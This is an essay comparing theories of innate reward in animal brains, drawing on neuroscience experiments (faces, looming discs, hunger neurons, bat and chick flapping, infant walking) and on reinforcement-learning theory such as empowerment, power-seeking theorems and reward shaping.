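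Some evidence also suggests that the superior colliculus can detect faces. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (2014), Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues recorded from 605 neurons, 216 of which responded to their pictures. The neurons responded faster to three dark blobs on a bright oval than to photographs or line drawings of faces. Blurring the images made no difference, as expected of a low-resolution detector. However, these monkeys had presumably seen plenty of faces, so the recordings don't establish that the response was innate.

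The tracking experiments can be explained without assuming that the newborn's detector produces a reward. Newborns can't follow a moving object smoothly. They hold their gaze until the object has drifted about ten degrees to the side and then quickly shift it to catch up, so Morton and Johnson describe the behaviour as repeated orienting. They also warn that by "preference" they do not mean motivated interest. As far as anyone has shown, the behaviour is a reflex. If a newborn learned some arbitrary act, such as sucking faster, because it brought a face into view, that would be evidence of a reward.

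The orienting also fades early. In a later experiment by the same group, babies sat on an adult's lap in a slowly rotating chair and had to turn to keep a picture in sight. Those aged 23 to 30 days followed a face further than two of the three comparison patterns, but those aged 34 to 43 days showed no significant preference. When the researchers measured how long babies looked at a picture straight ahead, babies preferred faces at ten weeks but not at five. Morton and Johnson explain this with a second mechanism, Conlern, which learns about faces from what the first mechanism makes the baby look at.

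### Mice and looming discs

In 2013, Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister developed a test for mice in which a dark disc expands rapidly on a grey screen, like the outline of a diving hawk. According to *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* (2024), laboratory mice respond by running or freezing, and the superior colliculus coordinates the response.

*Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment. When the disc expanded overhead, the mice ran to a refuge in 42 of 56 trials, typically within half a second. When it expanded on a screen to the side, they escaped in only 36 of 68 trials and took about 1.8 seconds. The same shape is therefore less alarming to the side, where a bird is less likely to be.

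The way a disc moves also affects how the mouse responds. *Different coding characteristics between flight and freezing in dorsal periaqueductal gray* (2022) compared expanding discs with discs that swept across the screen. Expanding discs mainly caused flight and sweeping discs mainly caused freezing, which makes sense if a bird passing over has not yet noticed the mouse. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* (2018) tested 58 mice that had never seen a looming disc, and these also fled or froze. All this fits a set of simple detectors with separate responses, and none of it requires the mouse to recognise a bird.

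But running for cover within half a second looks like a reflex, and Byrnes agrees. He uses the mouse's bird detector as an example of the brainstem acting without the learning parts of the brain, which makes sense when a single mistake is fatal. The disc could also act as a punishment, but the escapes alone don't show whether it does. One could test this by playing a tone before each disc and seeing whether the mouse later fears the tone alone. If discs can teach a mouse to fear other things, the detector also contributes to the reward function. Researchers have begun to use looming discs in this area, for example in *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* (2025), which is about fear learned without pain.

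### Hunger neurons

The evidence for a reward is better for hunger. A group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces AgRP, a peptide that makes animals hungry, and becomes active when the body is short of energy. Artificially activating these neurons makes a well-fed mouse eat. The neurons could be switching on a feeding reflex or raising the reward for food, as in the berry example.

Nicholas Betley, Scott Sternson and colleagues reported in 2015 that activity in these neurons can also drive learning. Mice avoided having the neurons activated and came to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing them. These flavours and places had no fixed link to feeding, so a feeding reflex can't explain the preference. The neurons seem to produce an unpleasant signal, and the animal learns to do whatever reduces it.

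This supports Byrnes's general picture but complicates the formula. Hunger has to change the weight on sweetness and also add a negative reward of its own, which depends on the state of the body even when there is nothing to taste. The evidence also doesn't show how many other drives work this way, because feeding is one of the few cases where nearly everyone, including Cannell, already accepts some innate preferences.

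### Imprinting and proxy matching

A crude detector that responds to three dark blobs may be enough to make a newborn look towards faces, but an adult's feelings about other people depend on recognising them much more accurately. The cortex learns to do this, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will store what it learns.

Cannell calls his proposed solution correlation-guided proxy matching. The genome only has to specify a circuit that detects a rough version of something important. While the animal is young, that circuit and certain cortical neurons tend to be active at the same time, because both respond to the same things in the world. The brain uses this correlation to find those neurons and connect them to the innate response.

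Filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick learns to follow its mother, is an example. The chick's genes can't contain a picture of its particular mother. But chicks have an unlearned preference for face-like figures, even when raised in the dark, according to *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* (2020). This preference is coarse, but in a farmyard it usually directs the chick's attention to a hen. The chick then learns what that hen looks like and follows her rather than other hens.

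Work by Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and others in the 1980s suggests that the bias and the learning depend on different parts of the chick's brain. Damage to one region of the forebrain stopped chicks from imprinting on an object they had been shown, but they still preferred a stuffed hen to a box. Johnson later applied this two-part explanation to babies.

Byrnes thought that proxy matching was close to his own view, and he suggested how it might work in a mammal's visual system:

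1. The superior colliculus scores the scene with its fixed detector.
2. It sends the score, indirectly, to part of the amygdala, which uses it as the correct answer in a lesson.
3. That part of the amygdala also receives detailed visual information from the cortex, and learns to predict the score from it.
4. The crude score and the learned prediction both go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where either can set off the innate reaction.
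5. As the animal grows up, the learned prediction may gain influence and the crude score lose it. The learning may also stop after a critical period.

Cannell doubted that this would be quite enough. Suppose a programmer wants to train an accurate cat detector on pictures that a bad detector has labelled, and a fifth of the pictures show cats. A network that learned those labels exactly would also learn the mistakes. He suggested that the brain also uses the cortex's general model of what things look like. The learned detector would then accept only what resembles the examples from the critical period, and might reject a stuffed toy that would fool the crude detector.

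He also asked why the crude detector couldn't be in the amygdala, next to the part that learns. Byrnes replied that visual signals reach the amygdala through connections that are partly random. A learning circuit can cope with that because it learns what each input means, but a fixed detector can't. Byrnes is reasoning about how the circuit would have to be designed, and neither of them cited an experiment that traces all five steps in one animal.

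One objection to heuristic rewards is that adults' wants are too subtle to come from blob detectors. Proxy matching weakens this objection, because a subtle want could have begun with a blob detector that no longer matters. Proxy matching also makes the theory harder to test in adults, since the original cue may have little effect by then. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* (2011) discusses the possibility that traces of the newborn's bias still help adults to detect faces, so later learning may not completely replace the original detector.

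### What cell atlases add

If the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small circuits with separate jobs, they should also contain many types of cell. Until recently, nobody could check this across a whole brain. In 2023, several groups published atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons into types, mainly by which genes each neuron has switched on.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews these atlases. They contain thousands of cell types, with the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum have far more neurons per type. Areas of the cortex mostly share the same types, with modest variations, whereas most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own.

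The greater variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem is surprising if you expect the cortex to be the most complicated part of the brain at every level. In 2004 the retina expert Richard Masland estimated that the cortex might contain as many as a thousand cell types. Chen and Macosko think that the cortex grew during evolution by adding copies of the same units, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem gained new kinds of cell for new jobs. They describe the hypothalamus and brainstem as an elaborate reward function.

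The atlases fit Byrnes's division of the brain, but Chen and Macosko's review isn't independent support for it, since they thank him for the idea and for help with the writing. Their paper has also not yet passed peer review. The match is imperfect too, because they include the thalamus among the most diverse areas, while Byrnes groups it with the parts that learn.

A larger difficulty is that having many cell types doesn't imply having many drives. Chen and Macosko's own example of a complicated job is swallowing, which needs dozens of muscles to contract in order and has to fit in with breathing. Swallowing could use many special cell types without adding anything to the reward function, and so could breathing or fleeing from a disc. So the number of types suggests that the genome specifies a lot of detail in these regions, but we can't tell from it how much of that detail concerns rewards.

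Experiments that stimulate particular cells give more direct evidence. Chen and Macosko list groups of cells in rodents that can produce thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea or something like loneliness. In people, electrodes in the midbrain or hypothalamus have caused sudden despair, shame and extreme generosity. Such specific effects seem hard to explain if the only innate reward is a general one. But activating a cell artificially does not show what normally activates it. A learned judgement in the cortex might activate the cells for shame without any simple cue.

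### A taste for mathematics

Cannell's main objection was that the superior colliculus could not possibly hold a separate detector for each thing people enjoy, such as language, mathematics, science fiction and videos of fractals. He thought a reward for information gain explained all of them. He estimated that it accounted for about 99% of what people like to look at and listen to, and that the remaining 1% came from weak innate biases, such as those for sweet food and against bitter food.

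Byrnes agreed that there is no mathematics detector. He claimed only that specific cues are part of the reward function alongside curiosity, and proposed settling on "more than 0% and less than 100%". Both men thought thousands of lines of pseudocode plausible, which would be ample room for simple cues but far too little to list everything people enjoy.

Byrnes and Cannell tried to settle the dispute by asking why people would rather look out on a river than on a brick wall. Byrnes said that after several years neither view offers new information, yet flats with a river view still cost more, so people must have some innate visual preference. Cannell answered that the light and weather on a river keep changing, and that a river suggests places to explore, which he counted as an effect of empowerment. Byrnes replied that when his family moved house, his wife hung the same paintings as before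 and left a pile of unseen ones in storage. Cannell said that people hang pictures largely for the benefit of others. Both explanations can be made to fit almost any fact of this kind, and Byrnes eventually conceded that neither could predict what people hang on their walls.

Byrnes's better argument is that curiosity alone gives too little direction. A child could spend a lifetime finding new patterns in the colours of pebbles or among the prime numbers, but children reliably learn to speak instead. Byrnes doubts that speech seems more promising than birdsong to a baby who doesn't yet understand any words. He therefore expects the brainstem to have at least a rough innate detector that makes speech sounds more interesting.

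Cannell replied that babies hear speech all day and birdsong only occasionally, so they may not need an innate bias towards speech. He added that other rewards, such as food, already steer a child towards situations where learning is useful. He still allowed that some such bias may exist, and he accepted that fixed circuits below the cortex largely control an infant for the first few years. But he doubted that the superior colliculus has much to do with an adult's decision to spend ten minutes looking at a painting.

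The experiments on faces and looming discs can't resolve that doubt, because they measure quick reactions in newborns and mice. The capacity objection rules out a separate detector for every human pleasure, but Byrnes never held that view. A person could come to love mathematics through curiosity, through the praise of a teacher whose approval was innately rewarding, or both, without the genome encoding anything about mathematics.

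## Which reward would evolution install

Curiosity and a teacher's praise can lead someone to mathematics only if the brain already finds them rewarding, and that still needs a genetic explanation. Selection shaped reward functions, so we should expect to find the ones whose owners learned to behave in ways that left more descendants. Cannell argues that a general reward for keeping options open, with a few additions, would have done this best.

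His argument starts from the estimate that reproduction lies about 10<sup>11</sup> neural cycles after birth, too far ahead for any brain to plan. But the early steps of a good plan depend little on its final goal. Whether a child will go on to raise a large family, found a monastery or sail round the world, at the age of five it does well to stay healthy, learn to talk and make friends. The idea that most final goals call for similar means is known as instrumental convergence. A brain that rewarded these common means would benefit the child whatever the final goal, and a single formula that rewards having options would be far more compact than a list of everything worth having.

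Cannell also argues from uncertainty. People's wants change, and errors in predicting them accumulate, so the best forecast of what someone will want in the distant future covers many possibilities. He thinks that planning for empowerment is equivalent to planning for that whole range of possibilities, at least for a wide class of values.

In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he put the convergence into a formula:

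lim<sub>β→1</sub> f(Σ<sub>t</sub> β<sup>t</sup> P(w<sub>t</sub>)) ≈ f(Σ<sub>t</sub> β<sup>t</sup> V(w<sub>t</sub>))

Here w<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at time t, V is how much the agent values that state, P is how much power the agent has in it, and f is a planner that turns a total into a plan. The discount factor β sets how much the future counts. If β is 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for half a percent of an immediate one, and if β is 0.999, it counts for 95%. According to the formula, once an agent cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present, planning for power and planning for what it values produce the same plan.

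Cannell accepts some exceptions, which is why the title of his post includes "almost". The formula fails for an agent that wants to die, and it covers only the long-term part of what people value. Someone who buys an expensive meal and eats it at home alone trades options for pleasure, which a pure empowerment drive would never lead them to do.

### What the power theorems prove

Cannell refers to theorems about convergence but does not give a proof. The closest results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Turner and colleagues consider an agent in a world with a finite number of states, each with some reward. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much discounted reward as possible. They ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent could have, rather than for one fixed reward function.

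They define the power of a state as how well, on average, an agent starting there could satisfy its goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*<sub>R</sub>(s) − R(s)]

The discount factor γ plays the same role as Cannell's β. R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V*<sub>R</sub>(s) is the largest total discounted reward that the agent could collect starting from s, and E averages over the reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

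Suppose that the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in an inescapable dead end gets that state's reward for ever, which averages 1/2. If it can instead choose between two states and stay in the better one, it can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n states to choose from, it can expect n/(n + 1):

| States the agent can move to and stay in | Power | One-step empowerment |
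|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 bits |

Both measures rise with the number of options here, but empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes and involves no goals, while power depends on which goals the average includes. If the only goal is to sit in the dead end, the dead end has the most power. Turner and colleagues also describe situations in which their measure gives the intuitive answer and empowerment does not.

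Their theorems rely on shuffling rewards among states. For example, at a fork with no way back, where the left path leads to one place and the right path leads to three, a patient agent heads for whichever of the four places has the highest reward. Across all possible assignments of the same four rewards, the highest is on the right three-quarters of the time, so going right is optimal for most of them. The general theorem says that if the right side contains a copy of everything on the left, once the states are renamed, then at least as many shuffled reward functions favour the right as favour the left. This holds for any initial reward function.

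The copy has to be exact, and the agent must have no other way of reaching the places in question. The version that holds at every discount rate requires whole routes to match as well as destinations, a condition Turner and colleagues say is hard to satisfy. A more widely applicable version covers agents that care only about average reward over an endless future, and it requires a match only between the places or loops where they finally settle.

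In their Pac-Man example, a ghost will kill the player if the player goes left, and the game will then stay on the "game over" screen. By going elsewhere, the player can reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Avoiding immediate death therefore maximises average reward for most reward functions over the game's states, even though hardly any of these functions resemble the usual score. This supports the most modest part of Cannell's argument, that staying alive is useful for most long-term aims.

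### What remains unproved

Cannell's formula requires much more than that most reward functions favour the same branch at a fork. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled reward functions put the best place on the left, and an agent with one of those would choose the wrong branch by maximising power. More patience would not help it, because the longer it expects to stay somewhere, the more reason it has to go left. The agents that do best by going right settle in three different places, and power alone gives no reason to prefer any of them.

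Pursuing power can also be a detour for most agents. Turner and colleagues found an environment where this is true for most reward functions. Power is an average over goals, so a state that is excellent for a minority of goals can have high power even if most goals are slightly easier to achieve elsewhere.

In the limit Cannell uses, where the discount factor γ approaches 1, power also stops distinguishing between states if an agent can move from either one to the other in a single step. Turner and colleagues prove that the power of two such states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. This is because a patient agent loses little by starting in one state if it can easily move to the other. Power could therefore keep an animal away from a cliff, but it would be little help in choosing between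 two neighbouring meadows.

Real animals are not close to the limit. Cannell acknowledges that death bounds how patient anyone can be. If an animal has an even chance of surviving each year, a benefit ten years away is worth less than a thousandth of the same benefit now.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves another negative result. Neither power nor any other goal that counts as useful for almost all ends can rank every option an agent might face, so in many situations knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict what the agent will do. The paper argues that predictions improve when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, but young animals rarely have such a chance.

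In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad raises a more basic objection to counting shuffled rewards. Thorstad imagines an agent that values being shut down at 3 and nothing else at more than 2. It will choose to be shut down, even though many shuffled versions of its values would lead it to do something else, because it acts on the values it has. Thorstad is writing about whether AI systems would disempower humanity, but the point applies equally to animals. Selection did not assign rewards at random, because food, mates and offspring contributed to fitness in every generation and most other things an animal could bring about did not.

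Thorstad also shows how easily counting states can go wrong. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled reward functions favour going there. If the agent treats all those states as much the same, as a sensible agent arguably would, the number of states no longer determines what it will do. Empowerment had the same problem with the agent that preferred a hole with an echo, because counting options is useful only if something has already determined which differences between them matter.

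The argument from uncertainty holds in a weaker form, because an animal's future needs will probably resemble those of its ancestors. If its needs were completely unpredictable, power averaged evenly over all possible goals would be a good score for its plans. An average that reflected its likely needs would instead give most of its weight to food, warmth, safety and mates, and the power of a state would mainly measure how well it gave access to them. The general reward would then be quite similar to a list of specific ones.

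### The lock picks

Byrnes objects that a young animal couldn't calculate the general reward even if it would be useful. He imagines deciding in the morning whether to put a set of lock picks in his pocket. The picks would let him in if he got locked out of somewhere, but they take up space, add weight, and make an arrest more likely if the police search him. They may be worth carrying in a city, but probably not on a remote mountain.

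Suppose, using invented numbers, that the picks add 0.2 bits to his empowerment in the city and subtract 0.1 bits on the mountain. If p is the probability that he will spend the day in the city, the expected change is 0.2p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above one third. He could not learn whether carrying the picks was empowering by studying them and his bedroom, however closely. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a utility that was both local and universal, but Byrnes concludes that working out what is empowering is neither local nor universal.

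An adult can estimate p from his plans for the day, but a newborn has no comparable knowledge of its future. Byrnes points out that kittens benefit from practising pouncing, young bats from practising flapping and babies from practising grasping. Flapping is at first as useless to a newborn bat as to a newborn human, so a calculation based only on immediate results would give the same answer for both, although only the bat will ever fly.

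Cannell again answered that an animal needs only an estimate based on what it knows so far, not omniscience. A newborn's estimates would be about things such as controlling its limbs, moving its head and making sounds. The animal would form them by sampling actions it is already likely to take, so any inborn tendency towards particular actions would automatically influence the estimates.

This answers the objection that the calculation is impossible. Someone who had no idea where he would be could set p at one half, get an expected gain of 0.05 bits and take the picks. But if he lives on the mountain, he will never use them. An animal can therefore have an empowerment drive without knowing where it will live, but the drive may not pick out the skills it will need.

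The reply also raises the same short-horizon problem as play-fighting. Cannell expects an empowerment reward because it approximates very distant goals, but a newborn can estimate little beyond the next few seconds. He connects the two through the value function, which passes value back to the states that lead to good outcomes. This extends foresight, but the value function would still be adding up a series of short-term options. A benefit that first appears in adulthood would not affect the value function until the animal had lived through something similar or learned enough to predict the benefit.

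The genome could close the gap by making young bats likely to flap. Cannell allows for this, but the genome would then have to encode knowledge specific to bats.

### Rewards for limited learners

Machine-learning researchers have turned the question of which reward to give an agent into a formal problem. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto set it out in 2009 and 2010 as the optimal reward problem. In the version given by Zheng and colleagues in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), an agent spends a lifetime learning from an intrinsic reward, and a designer judges that reward by how much extrinsic reward, such as points in a game, the agent has collected by the end. If the extrinsic reward is fitness, the best intrinsic reward is

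r* = argmax<sub>r</sub> E[fitness of an agent that learns from r],

where E averages over the environments in which the agent might find itself. Evolution does the outer search for r, and each animal does the learning. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a similar arrangement in 1991. Their creatures inherited one network that evaluated situations and stayed fixed for life, and another that chose actions and learned from those evaluations.

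Fitness itself would be the best reward for producing fitness in an agent with unlimited foresight, but another reward can be better for an agent with limited foresight. A simple case shows why. Suppose an animal can eat berries, which give 1 unit of energy per minute, or nuts, which give 9 units each but take three minutes: one to crack the shell, one to dig out the kernel and one to eat. The animal plans two minutes ahead and replans every minute. More energy always means more offspring.

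If energy is the animal's only reward, two minutes of eating berries score 2. A plan that starts with a nut scores at most 1, because eating the nut falls outside the two-minute horizon. The animal therefore eats berries all day and gets 60 units of energy an hour. Suppose its brain also gives a reward of 3 for cracking a shell. The best two-minute plan then starts with cracking. Once the shell is open, digging out the nut and eating it scores 9 within two minutes, which beats the 6 for cracking two more shells, so the animal finishes the nut. It eats 20 nuts an hour and gets 180 units of energy.

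The animal with the "wrong" reward gets three times as much energy. An animal that could plan three minutes ahead would get the same 180 units with a reward for energy alone, so the extra reward is useful only because it makes up for a short planning horizon. The extra reward has no effect below 1, and above 4.5 the animal would starve because it would always crack another shell rather than finish the nut it has opened.

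*Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) similarly explains that a substitute reward can partly compensate when an agent cannot plan well or cannot see everything relevant. *Internal rewards mitigate agent boundedness* (2010), by Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis, addresses the same subject.

In this framework, whether empowerment or specific cues make the better reward depends on the environment. A reward for open shells works well if every generation finds the same nuts, but if the food changes from one generation to the next, shells may be irrelevant and a broader reward for control or information gain could work better.

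Researchers have since automated the search for useful rewards. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) credits Singh and colleagues with showing that intuition is not always enough to devise a good reward, and lists several methods for finding one. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019), for example, built intrinsic rewards from game points and used an evolutionary search to find the best settings. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), by Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh, instead uses gradients to adjust the reward in small steps while the agent learns.

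The best reward can also change as the learner improves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a learner that begins by choosing actions at random. The designer gives the worst action the lowest possible reward and every other action the highest, and the learner stops choosing the worst one. The designer then penalises the second-worst action as well, and the learner stops choosing that too. With five actions, only the best would be left after four rounds. During the first round, the second-worst action earns as much as the best, so the reward describes the actions' worth poorly, but the learner can use it to improve immediately. Innate drives that appear or fade with age could be useful for a similar reason. However, this designer knows the ranking of the actions and watches the learner's progress, but a genome can reflect only what tended to help earlier generations.

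### Cues that guide and cues that become ends

In the nut example, an oversized reward for cracking shells becomes an end in itself. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward in 1999 that avoids this for an agent that learns the best policy. It is called potential-based shaping. Each state has a potential, Φ, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward:

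F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that, for a baby, standing has a potential of 1 and sitting has a potential of 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Standing up gives a reward of 0.9. Sitting down again gives a reward of −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later, so the baby gains nothing overall from the cycle. If it instead received an ordinary bonus of 1 each time it stood up, it could keep accumulating reward by repeatedly standing up and sitting down.

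The same cancellation happens along any path. After discounting, the extra rewards add up to the potential of the last state, discounted by its distance, minus the potential of the first. On an endless path, the last state's contribution shrinks to zero. Every course of action from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best one stays the best. The agent may still learn faster, because it gets a hint immediately instead of waiting for a distant result. A planner that looks only two minutes ahead isn't guaranteed to keep the same best plan, because the potential of the last state it considers still affects the total.

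Curiosity bonuses don't fit the original formula well, since they usually depend on what the agent has already seen. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the method to a wider class of such rewards and proves that the best policies remain the same.

Shaping helps clarify where Cannell and Byrnes disagree about inborn knowledge. Many learning algorithms update the value function V using a prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward. If the learner starts life with V equal to Φ instead of zero, its first error is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It would have had the same error if it had started from zero and also received the shaping reward. An inborn preference in the value function, where Cannell tends to place such preferences, therefore works like shaping. It points a young animal in a useful direction, and experience can then overwrite it. If the preference is in the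 reward function, as Byrnes proposes, it remains part of what the animal is learning to obtain.

The earlier thought experiment with the dyed animal could distinguish these two cases, but only if it ran long enough for the animal to unlearn an inborn value. A liking for sand should fade with experience if it came from an inborn value, but should last if it came from an inborn reward, unless the drive weakens with age.

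There is no particular reason to expect evolution to have installed only potential-based rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* points out that designers sometimes choose rewards that change the theoretically best policy, such as bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states, because they help the agent learn a good policy sooner. A guarantee about the best policy doesn't benefit an animal that never reaches that policy in its lifetime. The bonus of 3 for cracking shells triples the animal's energy even though it is not potential-based.

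### A general reward with specific additions

Byrnes asked Cannell to imagine two learning algorithms in identical bodies, one with a general empowerment reward and the other with the same reward plus extra rewards for learning a few abilities that suit its body, such as standing. Byrnes thought the second would learn to do everything the first did, but faster and more reliably, especially early on. If so, he said, we should expect to find such extra rewards in the brain.

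Cannell had already disputed that evolution needed to speed up this kind of learning, pointing out that most babies take about a year to learn to walk, a pace he called "hardly fast". He also repeated his capacity objection, this time about the brainstem. But walking might take even longer without help, and Byrnes was proposing rewards for only a few abilities typical of the species. Byrnes agreed that people learn ballet and touch-typing without anything in the brainstem devoted to them, and that a baby with a strange new gripper attached to its hand would eventually learn to use it.

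The optimal reward problem gives Byrnes an argument, because a mixed reward includes the purely general one as the special case where every specific term has a weight of zero. The best mixture therefore can't do worse than the general reward alone, as long as building the specific terms takes no extra resources. By the same reasoning, adding a general reward to a list of cues can't make the best available reward worse. The argument counts against a pure version of either theory, but it doesn't determine how large each part should be.

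Byrnes's claim that the second learner would do all the same things is less secure. It holds if the additions work like potentials or are too small to change what the learner eventually prefers. Otherwise the second learner may end up wanting to stand for its own sake, even when sitting would leave it with more options. Poorly chosen additions could also slow it down or starve it, as in the nuts example. Byrnes was also tentative about reliability. He based that claim on reinforcement-learning programs' reputation for being hard to get working, and said he didn't know whether the reputation was deserved.

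The lock-pick example suggests that adding specific rewards would help most with abilities that every generation needs but that bring a young animal little immediate benefit, such as flapping for a bat. A general reward would be more useful for things that no ancestor encountered, such as a keyboard. A genome that specified both would need to encode specific rewards for only a few of the abilities the animal might eventually learn.

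## What infants and young animals do before they could know

Young animals are the best place to look for specific rewards like these. An adult who avoids cliffs may have fallen once, heard warnings or thought about the danger, but a newborn hasn't had time to do any of these. It has only a limited model of the world and has never experienced the benefits that practice will bring in adulthood. If its brain rewards specific cues, it should want certain things at ages typical of its species, whether or not they have benefited it. If its brain estimates how many options it has, it should be drawn to whatever its actions visibly change, and its wants should shift as it discovers what its body can do.

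To judge whether an innate reward drives a behaviour, we need to know whether the animal could have learned the behaviour and whether it will work for the chance to do it, as well as the animal's age. An innate drive can appear late, as sexual desire does, and an early behaviour can be a reflex with no reward behind it.

### Flapping before flight

Byrnes said that newborn bats flap constantly and newborn humans never do. He thought babies have innate drives of their own, to grasp, stand and walk. Cannell replied that one general signal could produce both patterns, because an agent seeking control of its limbs would flap if it had a bat's long arms and flail if it had a baby's short ones.

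Newborn bats flap very little. In *Behavioural Patterns and Postnatal Development in Pups of the Asian Parti-Coloured Bat*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) filmed 11 pups from 3 to 35 days of age. Crawling and head movements peaked at 6 days, and flapping and spreading the wings at about 15 days. Three other works give ages for other species: *Ontogeny of flight in the little brown bat, Myotis lucifugus* (Powers, Kandarian and Kunz, 1991); *Morphological, olfactory, and vocal development in big brown bats*; and *Rapid behavioral changes during early development in Peters' tent-making bat (Uroderma bilobatum)*.

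| Species | Flapping | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Big brown bat | From day 7 or 8, when people hang the pup by its feet and encourage it | Day 27 or 28 for most |
| Little brown bat | From day 10, when dropped | Short flights at day 17, sustained at day 24 |
| Asian parti-coloured bat | Peaks at about day 15, stops after day 25 | As early as day 22 in the wild |
| Peters' tent-making bat | Mostly days 27 to 34 | Not recorded directly |

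These ages weaken Byrnes's version of the example, since a week-old bat has had time to learn something about its wings. The benefit also arrives within weeks rather than years, though that is still far longer than the few seconds over which the simulated agents calculated their empowerment.

Flapping may have effects that a pup notices at once. The tent-making pups flapped hard enough to generate lift while they held on to the roof with their feet, and a general reward for control could respond to that lift. Byrnes accepts that curiosity might explain an occasional flap, but he thinks bats flap far too often for curiosity to be the only cause. Sun and colleagues counted 2,715 instances of flapping in 420 hours of video, or six to seven an hour for all the pups together. This average includes the days when the pups hardly flapped, and nobody has worked out how much flapping a general reward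 would produce.

It is also unclear how much the practice helps. Sun and colleagues report that pups that flapped and spread their wings more made their first flight earlier (a correlation of −0.46), though they did not master flying any faster. They give a probability of 0.01 that chance alone would produce a correlation this strong, but with only 11 pups it should be about 0.15, so the evidence seems weaker than they suggest. Pups in better physical condition also flapped more, and their condition could explain the earlier flights.

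Byrnes assumed that bats raised away from other bats would still flap, but he said he hadn't checked. There seems to be no controlled experiment on this. The pups that Sun and colleagues filmed lived with their mothers, but the mothers rarely made these movements, which makes simple copying less likely. Scientific American's *Baby Bats Babble through Childhood Like We Do* describes an experiment in which five pups each grew up with their mother but apart from other adults. The researchers in that experiment were studying calls.

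The rest of the evidence comes from people who care for orphaned bats. WIRES's *Update on flying fox pups rescued two weeks ago* (2011), from an Australian wildlife rescue service, describes three pups that were practising flapping at six weeks old, about six weeks before they were expected to fly. They were about four weeks old when rescued, and they were kept together. San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *Wheels Up, Lucas!* describes a fruit bat that keepers raised by hand after his mother died. He rocked back and forth, let go and fluttered towards a keeper before anyone began teaching him. These anecdotes favour Byrnes's guess, but they don't establish how much the bats had seen earlier.

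Birds provide better experiments. In *Wing-flapping develops in chickens made flightless by feather mutations*, Provine (1981) studied chicks that could never fly because they had no flight feathers. At 13 days they flapped about as fast as normal chicks, which can fly at that age. In *Preflight development of bilateral wing coordination in the chick (Gallus domesticus)*, Provine (1982) amputated one wing from day-old chicks and attached a prosthesis to some of the stumps to make their movement visible. The stumps still moved in time with the remaining wings.

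The chicks therefore didn't need the rewards of flight to develop the movement. But Provine made them flap by dropping them, and a response to being dropped need not involve reward. The experiments show that a movement can develop before it is useful, but not that the chick wants to make it. Early flapping may also have some immediate benefit. According to *Flapping before Flight*, young birds use their undeveloped wings together with their legs, for instance when they run up a slope.

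### From stepping to walking

Human newborns have a comparable reflex. When held upright with their feet on a table, they make stepping movements, months before they can support their own weight. Byrnes cited this as evidence that human walking involves more than a general learning mechanism. He is right, but the reflex could work like the firmware in his robot, with no reward involved.

The stepping reflex usually disappears at about two months, and people long assumed that the growing brain suppressed it. In the 1980s, Esther Thelen and her colleagues showed that babies who had stopped stepping would step again if their legs were in water, which suggests that their legs had become too heavy. Babies also keep kicking with alternating legs when they lie on their backs, and *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* credits Thelen's group with explaining how this kicking leads to walking. So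 babies start with a rhythm for moving their legs but still have to learn most of the skill of walking.

Learning to walk takes a lot of practice. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) recorded children between 12 and 19 months old during free play. The children averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. New walkers travelled farther and faster than expert crawlers, yet fell about as often. Adolph and colleagues suggest that being able to travel farther and faster without falling more motivates crawlers to change to walking.

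Their explanation fits empowerment well. If walking takes a child twice as far in a minute as crawling, the child can reach about four times as much open floor, which adds roughly 2 bits of empowerment. However, the comparison involves babies who could already walk, however badly. A baby who has never taken a step has not experienced this advantage, and might discover it by accident, by watching other people, or because it already likes being upright. Byrnes mentions the delight on a baby's face when it first stands up. That fits an innate drive, but the baby could also be delighted by a new view of the room or by its parents' applause.

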